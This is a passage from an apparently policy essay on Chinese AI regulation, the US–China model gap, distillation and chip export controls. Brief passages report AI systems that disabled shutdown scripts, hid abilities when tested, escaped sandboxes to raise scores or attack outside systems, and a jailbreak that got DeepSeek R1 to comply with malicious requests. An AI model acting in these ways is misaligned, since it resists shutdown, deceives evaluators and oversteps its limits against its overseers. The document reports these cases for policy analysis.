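1. It tests its training data and its model against a technical standard and writes up the results.
2. It sends the report to the cyberspace office of its province, with its list of blocked keywords, its test questions, its rules for the people who label data, and an account that officials can use to try the model.
3. The provincial office checks the documents, puts its own questions to the model and passes the case to the national regulator in Beijing.
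4. The national regulator may test the model again and ask for changes. If it is satisfied, it issues a filing number and adds the service to a public list.

A company that builds an app on somebody else's approved model only has to register with the provincial office.

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued the technical standard. The 2024 version lists 31 risks. The first group covers political risks, such as inciting people to overthrow the state or split the country, along with terrorism, violence and pornography. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial offences such as leaking trade secrets, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields like medicine.

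Reviewers must read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and 96% must be acceptable. The company must also ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a set of permitted questions, many of them about Chinese politics, history and culture, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything sensitive.

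None of these tests measures whether a model can find flaws in software, help someone make a pathogen or copy itself to another machine. The 2024 document called on providers to watch for AI that deceives people or modifies itself, but set no test for either. Concordia AI, a safety research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore, reported in its newsletter that China's first national standards on AI security, which came out in 2025, still dealt with current harms rather than frontier risks (AI Safety in China). Singer and Sheehan report that the specialised teams in the regulator's own audits focused heavily on how often models responded appropriately to politically sensitive questions.

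Baidu's ERNIE Bot is the usual example of a Chinese model that regulation held back. Baidu presented it on 16 March 2023 but opened it only to invited users. In April, the regulator published draft rules that would have required all training data and outputs to be true, accurate, objective and diverse, a standard no language model could meet. According to Singer and Sheehan, scholars publicly suggested ways to soften the draft, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the July version reflected many of the scholars' suggestions. Baidu opened ERNIE Bot to everyone on 31 August.

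Baidu waited five and a half months, but the rules were in force for only the last 16 days. For most of that time, it was waiting for the government to decide what the rules would be. It also kept developing the model, announcing ERNIE 3.5 in June and ERNIE 4.0 in October.

The measures set no deadline for a decision, and lawyers who handle filings usually estimate several months for a new provider. The regulator accepted 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023, which may mean it has become quicker. Established developers don't seem to wait months for each new model. DeepSeek put its V3 model into its public app in late December 2024 and R1 less than four weeks later. So the filing system delays newcomers and takes some engineering time from every developer, but it has not stopped the leading Chinese companies from releasing models in quick succession.

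### What the filing rules leave out

Article 2 of the measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a much stronger model and have it write code for the next one without filing anything. Article 7 regulates training data, including copyright and personal information, but only for providers that offer services to the public.

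A developer must make a filing when it offers a model to the Chinese public as a service, but not just for publishing the model's weights. In October Beijing introduced export controls on AI, but Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, concluded that they would not end open-weight releases.

One Chinese procedure does begin before a model exists. In late 2023 the government finalised rules on science and technology ethics that require reviews of some AI applications during research and development, according to AI Safety in China. The list of projects that need a second, expert review includes algorithms able to mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous systems that make decisions affecting safety or health. In principle, a reviewer could stop a dangerous training run. But the developer's own ethics committee normally does the first review, and high capability alone doesn't put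 a model on the list for the second.

A comprehensive AI law could fill the gap, but China has been slow to write one. Singer and Sheehan say the government put off its plans while Chinese developers were trying to catch up with ChatGPT, and made piecemeal changes instead. In October 2025 the legislature added a passage on AI to the Cybersecurity Law but gave developers no new binding duties (AI Safety in China). A Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting this August that China was accelerating research into broader legislation, and in the autumn Chinese experts were circulating drafts of their own. The official's reference to research suggests a binding law is still some way off.

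Regulators have moved faster on particular products. Since 15 July China has had rules for services that imitate a person, such as virtual companions. The draft of last December would have made providers remind users to take a break after two hours, hand the conversation to a human if someone threatened suicide, and carry out a security assessment once a service had a million registered users. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike agents as the rules' start date approached. Chinese regulation can clearly make large companies withdraw a product. But these rules protect users from dependence and manipulation, and a developer can obey them without delaying the training of its next model.

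A policy on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, comes closer to the American worries. In May the internet regulator, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk of such systems, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters story in The Standard. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by their agents, and users should keep the final say over decisions. China is also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says would be the first in the world. Most Chinese AI standards so far are formally voluntary.

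### The safety framework and its three editions

TC260 also writes the AI Safety Governance Framework, the most complete official Chinese account of AI risks, and has published a new edition each September since 2024.

TC260 included loss of control in the first edition, writing that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. In the 2025 edition, it added that this could follow a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control one of its principles, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, another version of the Reuters story. TC260 also acknowledged in that edition that people could misuse open-source models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this acknowledgement a significant development but found the remedy unsatisfying,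 because TC260 proposed only to "strengthen" the assessment of how security flaws spread from such models.

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay, though it must have drafted most of the document earlier. In the preface, the committee writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development through recursive self-improvement, and that people should be alert to whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. Amodei gave much the same reason for slowing down.

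TC260 has also replaced some of the speculation with cases. A box on unexpected behaviour describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, models that hid their abilities when they detected a test, and models that broke out of isolated environments into real outside systems to raise their scores. The last example closely resembles the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. The committee also notes that users can remove the safety mechanisms from open models and that the developer can't fix every copy afterwards.

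In its principles, the committee calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), although it also wants work on shared norms for catastrophic risks. It does not conclude that developers should slow down. It also lists American-style export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. A Chinese official can therefore cite the framework both to support tighter supervision of self-improving systems and to reject Amodei's plan to restrict chips.

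The framework gets most of its authority from the internet regulator, which guided the drafting. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the regulator's data and technology centre, research institutes and companies among the drafters. A commentary in the Korean outlet OhmyNews puts the number of participating organisations at 26. The framework is neither a law nor a standard, so a developer can ignore it without breaking a rule.

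The framework may matter more for the rules that follow it. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which covers the 2025 edition, the regulator has not rushed to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, and keeps its influence through TC260's annual updates. Ideas from the framework can then enter national standards, and later detailed rules for each industry. The third edition contains safety guidelines for model research and development, a five-level grading of risks, and a long appendix on managing agents. Developers may have to follow some of this if the mandatory standard on agents adopts it.

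The table shows when each instrument applies to a developer.

| Instrument | Before or during training | Internal use | Open-weight release | Public service in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures and filing (2023) | Only rules on data, for models that will serve the public | Exempt | No filing needed for the weights alone | Yes, before launch |
| Science and technology ethics review (2023) | Yes, for some projects | Not directly | Not directly | Not directly |
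| Rules on human-like AI (July 2026) | Not as a limit on capability | No | No | Yes |
| Policy on agents (May 2026) | General duties to prevent and control misbehaviour | No approval needed | No approval needed | Yes, mainly for agents in use |
| Safety framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Advice | Advice | Advice | Advice |

No published Chinese rule requires developers to show that a frontier model is under control before they train it or use it for research. In Hong Kong, Gao Wen suggested restricting systems that can rewrite their own goals, which would require a new rule.

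### What Chinese developers do about severe risks

Several Chinese companies have promised to set their own limits where the law leaves a gap. Sixteen signed domestic safety commitments around the time of DeepSeek-R1's release, similar to those Zhipu and Western companies had made in Seoul in 2024. A slightly expanded version in July 2025 gave more weight to frontier risks, but DeepSeek was absent from that round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The article also found that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul pledge had fulfilled it, though it described compliance as patchy worldwide.

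In Seoul, the companies also promised to publish frameworks setting out their risk thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the best-known outside grading of AI companies, found that Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published one this July, more than two years later, and neither had Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek.

The institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts, including Zeng Yi, the Beijing scientist who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, graded each company on an American scale from A to F. The institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall results and the results for four of the six areas.

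| Company | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | B- | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | C |
| Meta | D- | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | C- | F | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | F | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms but failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities. This is roughly what one would expect of companies whose government checks what a chatbot tells the public but not whether it could help with a cyberattack. The match is only rough because "current harms" also includes things like military use and privacy. The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings on safety frameworks mostly reflected Chinese regulation, and called leaving existential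 safety to the government "complete passivity".

The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the survey, and a company can get an F because reviewers found no evidence of a test, even if it ran one. The institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and counts support for its own statement on superintelligence as one of the 37 indicators. Even so, the missing frameworks are a matter of fact. xAI and the French company Mistral also failed, so the index doesn't show a purely Chinese problem.

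The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with Concordia AI, has set China's most detailed limits on severe risks. The limits include "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable danger in seven areas, among them cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and AI that does AI research without control. If a model crosses a red line, its development, deployment or both should halt. The laboratory's researchers first tested leading models in 2025, and none crossed a red line. The laboratory can't impose its lines on DeepSeek or Alibaba, but it has some influence. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs an expert group on AI safety whose vice-chairs come from state bodies, including a research institute of the police ministry. At the group's first meeting, in March, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", AI Safety in China reported.

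Concordia AI also runs a platform that tests models from 15 developers in China and abroad. *10 key insights*, its report on an early round, lists the risks covered as cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control (*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*). The platform gives each model a risk index in each area, which rises as the model gets better at dangerous tasks and falls as its safeguards improve. In May this year Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August the risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold (Concordia AI). These findings cover the whole field, so they can't be held against Chinese developers alone.

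American tests of Chinese models have produced worse results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, reported in September 2025 that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls, and DeepSeek has since replaced that model. But a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank found a similar problem when it tested coding models in 2025, concluding that most lacked enough protection against misuse for cyberattacks. The same think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon (AI Safety in China).

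That judgment may already be out of date. In August, about a month after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the model got round a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, called for particular vigilance against frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems.

Developers have begun to respond with measures like those American companies take, apparently without being ordered to. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in the autumn that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that ByteDance had set up a new safety department and that Moonshot was curbing Kimi's use for cyberattacks. But like the government's rules, a staged release and limits on cyberattacks affect who gets a model and what they can do with it. None of the measures is known to have delayed a Chinese training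 run.

### Carnegie's cycle and an American slowdown

The rules could change if an American slowdown let Chinese developers catch up. Singer and Sheehan theorize that Beijing loosens its control over technology companies when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong, and that the state of the economy can reinforce or counteract this tendency.

They divide the history since 2017 into four periods. Until early 2020 China thought it was catching up, so officials subsidised AI and hardly regulated it. Then Chinese companies came to dominate the world market for facial recognition, the economy rebounded from the pandemic, and the government felt able to be strict. It stopped Ant Group's share listing, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrote its first rules for algorithms. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, during an economic slump, ended that confidence. Over the following months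 regulators softened the generative AI measures, and the economic planning commission gained influence while the internet regulator lost it.

The fourth period began with DeepSeek's success in early 2025. Confidence returned but the economy stayed weak, and Singer and Sheehan say this put the two pressures in conflict for the first time. They saw early signs of tightening. Zhejiang province was reportedly screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers, and some of the company's staff had surrendered their passports.

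If the theory is right, an American slowdown that narrowed the gap would make Beijing more confident and so stricter with Chinese developers as they caught up. This is nearly the opposite of what Bessent fears. The theory also complicates the case for America racing, because a big American advance would encourage Beijing to loosen its rules, as ChatGPT did in 2023.

Three completed periods are not much evidence for a theory with two causes. The first one also fits awkwardly, because the economy was growing at around 6.5% a year while regulation stayed light. Feeling behind may matter more than the economy, or officials may simply not have known yet what there was to regulate. (Singer and Sheehan mention that the technology was new.)

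This year also doesn't fit well with the idea that China's government relaxes its rules when it feels behind. Anthropic's Mythos showed that American developers were ahead in a field that worries Chinese security officials, and in September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned of the danger to China's critical infrastructure. But the government issued the policy on agents, brought in the rules on human-like AI and started drafting a mandatory standard. Officials may be reacting to the danger itself, whoever is ahead. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said in May that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but that the government had not yet made up its mind about it.

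Tighter control also would not necessarily slow training. In the strict period from 2020 to 2022, the government targeted monopolies, recommendation algorithms and companies that listed shares abroad. Taking DeepSeek engineers' passports keeps their knowledge in China and probably doesn't slow their work. If Beijing came to see a Chinese lead as a national asset, it might both guard the laboratories more closely and give them more chips. The theory gives some reason to expect stricter supervision after an American slowdown, but it would suggest slower development only if Beijing extended that supervision to training and internal use.

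## How far Chinese progress depends on American progress

Chinese rules allow developers to train stronger models, but without American help they might lack the methods or the chips. Whether Amodei's limit on pacing holds depends on how much of that help they need.

### How large the gap is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one index of capability. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have matched American models' scores an average of seven months later.

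Others measure the gap in different ways. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) compares models by how people vote on their answers. CAISI, the American testing body, and Britain's AI Security Institute each run their own evaluations. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* describes the British institute's study. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* covers a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis based on LiveBench, a public set of tests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* surveyed the field in late November. Amodei's figure is the judgement of an executive who also sees his own company's unreleased models.

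| Who made the estimate | What they compared | Period | Chinese or open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models on its index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Stanford HAI | Top Chinese and American models, by users' votes | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
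| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Amodei | American and Chinese models generally | September 2026 | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Top Chinese and American models on LiveBench | October 2026 | 3% |
| Tom's Hardware | Publicly available models | November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

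The percentages are the least useful measures of the gap. Stanford's 2.7% comes from Arena, a site where people compare two answers and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI explains that the site turns the votes into ratings similar to those of chess players. The zero on that scale is arbitrary, so a percentage of the total rating means very little. Fortune (2026) puts the gap in March at 39 points, between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and a Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0. By the usual chess formula, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. In May 2023 the gap was more than 300 points, which implies about 85%. Chinese models have therefore come much closer on the questions people put to a chatbot, but ordinary questions don't separate two models that can both answer them well.

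LiveBench has a similar problem. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4, although DeepSeek's was only sixth in the world. On the harder mix of tests used by the company Artificial Analysis, the best Chinese model in late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, which was 28% lower than Claude Fable 5.2's 65. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against comparing models from every period on a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits only the models of its own period. Once a test becomes easy, all the good models score near the top and the lag seems to disappear.

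The date of a comparison matters too, because both sides improve in jumps. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index shortly after its release in July. By mid-September it was ninth, according to Sowetan's *As world debates AI risks, China closes tech gap with US* (2026). It fell because American companies had released new models. The gap will therefore look small if it is measured in the week of a big Chinese release.

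The measured lag can vary with the choice of tests, even for a single model. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, while the British institute put it within its range of four to seven months. Some Chinese models may also be better at what benchmarks measure than at other work. *GLM-5.3*, from Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, treats the scores of Z.ai's model as genuine but suggests that the model has a narrower range of abilities than the best American models. It adds that many laboratories, not only Chinese ones, buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind.

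Even Epoch AI's figures are hard to convert into one another. The open-weight models that trail by four months are 8 index points behind, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. Both figures can be right because American progress is uneven, but models that match the frontier of four months ago may take more than four months to reach the current one.

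All these tests also leave out finished models that American companies have not released, so the American lead is probably larger than the gap between public models. Six to nine months is a reasonable estimate of that public gap at the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware cites a comparison by Epoch that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic has released a stronger model since.

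### Following published work

The lag has stayed steady, which is some evidence that Chinese developers follow American ones. Epoch's figure of 14 points a year covers the period since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI's. If Chinese developers had been working in isolation, they should have fallen a long way behind at that point.

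OpenAI had not published its method. DeepSeek found one that worked, which was to reward the model for reaching correct answers, and published it. R1 therefore shows original engineering, but DeepSeek's engineers already knew from OpenAI's product that a model could improve greatly by thinking for longer. A developer who knows that an approach works can skip many failed experiments. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society makes this point in Sowetan, saying that American laboratories use huge amounts of computing power to advance the frontier and Chinese developers can learn from the results.

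The steady lag doesn't prove that Chinese progress depends on American progress, however. Researchers in both countries read the same papers, and companies in both have been increasing their spending at the same time, so the gap might stay at about seven months even if neither side copied the other.

American open-weight models also used to help Chinese developers. DeepSeek's first large language model, in 2023, largely followed the design of Meta's Llama. Chinese developers now have little to gain this way, because the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. Among small open models, one from the American company Thinking Machines has only just matched the score of an older one from Alibaba, according to Tom's Hardware. An American slowdown would therefore deprive Chinese developers of some hints about which research to pursue, but of hardly any open models worth building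 on.

### Distillation

Distillation, a common technique, gives a developer actual training data rather than hints. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, said in Senate testimony in April that the large AI companies routinely distil their own best models into smaller, cheaper ones. Outside researchers also distil models, and people in the field mostly regard this as legitimate. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

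In February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got round OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. By September, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation, and it blamed developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Reuters reported the later figure at the end of November in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, carried by The Business Times.

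On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly warned of distillation on an "industrial scale". According to the security news site CyberScoop, they wrote that distillation was the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, not just a supplement to it. They also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its report in Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Moonshot had already said in July that Kimi K3 owed its performance to original changes in its architecture. DeepSeek wrote in a 2025 paper in *Nature* that it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages it gathered contained many of them. China's commerce ministry called the accusation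 baseless. It said that American developers had themselves disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*.

The American companies have a commercial interest in these accusations, but there is also evidence from the Chinese side. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, and concluded that Chinese developers do train models on the answers of ChatGPT and other American systems, according to *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, an article on the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo. People describing their own work in such documents have no reason to support an American accusation.

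None of this shows how much worse the Chinese models would be without distillation. The number of exchanges is a poor guide, because a developer may learn much more from a few good answers than from a million poor ones. The best evidence so far comes from this autumn, when American companies got better at blocking distillation. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November and missed the date. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better American safeguards were part of the reason. Another said that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

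These accounts are anonymous and cover only a few months, but they fit what Kyle Chan, the Brookings researcher, told the US broadcaster VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expects the loss of American outputs to affect post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model for particular tasks, and so to delay updates between flagship models. Pretraining depends much more on compute.

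If the report that Moonshot switched to Google and Meta is right, Chinese developers depend more on the American industry as a whole than on any one company. If only Anthropic delayed, they would still have other models to learn from. The timing of releases also matters more than the timing of training, because outsiders cannot distil a model until its developer lets people use it.

Bessent went further on 8 September, telling an audience in Dallas, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." That is hard to reconcile with his statement the same day that America could not pause because the Chinese would not. A country that could only copy would run out of things to copy during an American pause, and would at best catch up. Distillation doesn't set a strict upper limit, because a developer can distil a model and then improve the copy with its own training. But if distillation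 is as central to Chinese AI as the American agencies say, pausing is less risky than Bessent says.

### American chips, bought and rented

Because China depends on American chips, Washington can slow Chinese developers with export controls, which reduce their access to compute regardless of how fast American developers move. But this dependence does not mean that an American slowdown would by itself slow Chinese developers, since American companies could slow their training without anyone selling China fewer chips.

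The United States has required licences to export Nvidia's H100 chips to China since 2022. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, relaxed its policy on the H200 and weaker chips. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review licence applications for these chips case by case instead of refusing them by default.

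Chinese companies also got access to Nvidia's best chips by renting them in other countries. The Financial Times, cited in Forbes Ukraine's *Китайські Alibaba та ByteDance тренують ШІ-моделі за кордоном, щоб отримати чипи Nvidia*, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance moved much more of their training to Singapore and Malaysia after April 2025, when Washington restricted a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. DeepSeek was an exception and trained in China, on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled before the ban. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the bureau confirmed in May 2026 that its licence requirement depends on where a company has its headquarters. A Chinese company therefore couldn't avoid the requirement by having chips delivered to a subsidiary abroad, but it could still rent chips that belonged to somebody else.

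A rule that took effect on 19 November largely closes that route. Data centres outside the United States now need a licence to provide companies headquartered in China with more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power. That is a low threshold for an industry whose larger clusters already had 100,000 chips in 2024. Operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, VOA reports. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies.

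Moonshot appears to be the most exposed. It rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that if it lost all its access abroad, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, and that capacity inside China could not make up for the loss. That would delay its next flagship, Kimi K4, until around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has been looking for chips to rent in Europe, although the new rule applies there too, and has reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

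Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Alibaba also relies heavily on foreign data centres, while other Chinese developers train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips. Losing rented compute would therefore hurt some developers badly and others much less. The bureau will review each request separately, so nobody yet knows how strictly it will apply the new rule.

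### How much Huawei can supply

Estimates of Huawei's output differ severalfold. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for its whole Ascend range.

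The estimates differ partly because people count different things. A die is a single piece of processed silicon, and each 910C contains two, so a forecast in dies can look twice as large as the same forecast in chips. Huawei also had a stock of dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and chips assembled from those aren't evidence of what Chinese factories can make. Fast memory is another limit, because a finished die is of little use without it. Officials who defend the controls also have a reason to present Huawei's output as small, while Nvidia, which wants to sell to China, has a reason to present it as large.

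Combined computing power matters more than the number of chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that leans towards keeping the export controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's chip output had about 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's. He expected the share to fall to 2% in 2027 because Nvidia's chips were improving faster. According to specifications published by Tom's Hardware, Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT can do 2,000 trillion calculations a second in its fastest mode, while Nvidia's Rubin can do 35,000 trillion in dense workloads. Huawei would therefore need about 17 of its chips to match one Rubin, before any losses in connecting them.

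Chinese chips have also been hard to train on. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips in 2025, after officials encouraged it to, and had to delay the release when the attempt failed, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). DeepSeek and Z.ai have kept working with Huawei since then. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can run reliably through a long training run and produce models close to the Western ones. Chan would judge China's independence by the quality of models trained entirely on Chinese chips. He expects the American lead to widen in the near term, but thinks the controls could leave China less vulnerable to them later.

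### Original work in Chinese laboratories

There is good evidence that Chinese engineers can do more than follow American work. When a model reads a long text, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word), and the memory this takes limits how many users each chip can serve. DeepSeek has published several ways of compressing this store. *The AI Race Just Got Awkward* (2026), a post on the personal blog insufferable.dev, calculates that a million tokens took up 389 gigabytes in DeepSeek's first model and less than one gigabyte in V4.1 Flash. The blogger also claims that Western companies have copied the technique without credit, which is hard to check because those companies publish few details of their designs.

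Ideas sometimes travel in both directions. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, began with the American researcher Keller Jordan in 2024. Moonshot made it work on much larger models, used a modified version to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and published the details. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, and says that a new design lets this model of 750 billion parameters perform like models three or four times its size. (Outsiders have yet to confirm that.)

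Most of these advances reduce the computing power needed to train or run models. This matters a great deal to a developer with too few chips, and can produce a better model from the same hardware. The advances have not yet produced a Chinese model that leads the world overall. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst behind the 3% figure, nevertheless thinks long-term American superiority is doubtful, because he attributes China's progress to growing expertise and to researchers who adapt their models well to the hardware they have.

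Chinese developers mostly blame a lack of compute for trailing American ones. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. In its December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek conceded that the model had less knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less computing power to train it. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. He said American companies could devote large amounts of compute to research, while Chinese ones used most of theirs to serve customers. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said at the same event that the gap might be widening.

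These developers would benefit if Washington relaxed the chip controls, so they have a reason to complain about them. But it doesn't help a company to tell customers and investors that it is falling behind, and Zhipu had listed its shares in Hong Kong that same week. If the developers are right, Chinese laboratories have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them. They save compute by letting American companies run the expensive experiments first. An American slowdown would reduce that saving, because Chinese developers would have to run more of the failed experiments themselves.

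### An illustration: America halves its pace

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose American models improve by 15 index points a year and Chinese models are 7.5 points, or half a year, behind. These round numbers are close to Epoch's. Suppose also that Chinese models have improved at the same pace until now, so the gap has stayed the same, and that America then halves its pace to 7.5 points a year.

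| Kind of Chinese progress | Chinese points a year | Gap after one year | Gap after two years | China draws level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 15 | 0 | China leads by 7.5 | After one year |
| Half dependent | 11.25 | 3.75 | 0 | After two years |
| Pure follower | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | Never |

"Half dependent" means that China slows by half the proportion that America does. America has slowed by 50%, so China slows by 25%, from 15 points a year to 11.25. It then gains 3.75 points a year on America and needs two years to close the 7.5-point gap.

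The same calculation works for other numbers:

*years until China draws level = gap ÷ (old pace × American slowdown × (1 − dependence))*

The slowdown and the dependence are both fractions between 0 and 1. If China were half dependent, it would catch up in 7.5 ÷ (15 × 0.5 × 0.5), or two years. If it were three-quarters dependent, it would need four years. Every catch-up time would double if the gap were a full year (15 points), the top of Amodei's range, or if America slowed by a quarter instead of a half.

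The result depends most on how much Chinese progress relies on American progress, which nobody has measured. The reliance is probably partial, since the evidence on distillation and reasoning models makes full independence unlikely and DeepSeek and Moonshot have done too much original work to be pure followers. ChinaTalk's estimate that the Chinese lag would roughly double without American models to follow also implies partial reliance. But with partial reliance, the result could still be anything from slightly more than a year to a decade or longer.

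The table assumes that a pure follower stays a fixed number of points behind. It might instead stay a fixed number of months behind, always reaching the level America had reached half a year earlier. It would then keep improving at the old speed for the first six months of an American slowdown, because it would still be following progress America made before the slowdown. The gap would shrink to 3.75 points and stay there. If America paused completely, a China that follows in this way would catch up in six months but would not move ahead, because it would have no further American progress to follow.

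The example also assumes that both countries start at the same speed, which may no longer be realistic. If the new chip rule cut an independent China to 10 points a year, China would gain only 2.5 points a year on a half-speed America and would take three years to catch up. And if AI is now speeding up American research as much as Amodei and METR believe, America's lead would grow if it didn't slow down. Some of the slowdown would then only keep that lead from growing.

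Finally, China's dependence on American progress can change during a slowdown. A Chinese company that could no longer count on new American results to copy might move engineers and chips to its own research. That research would probably go slowly at first, but estimates based on today's dependence would apply less the longer the slowdown lasted.

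## The evidence that Chinese firms want to serve world markets

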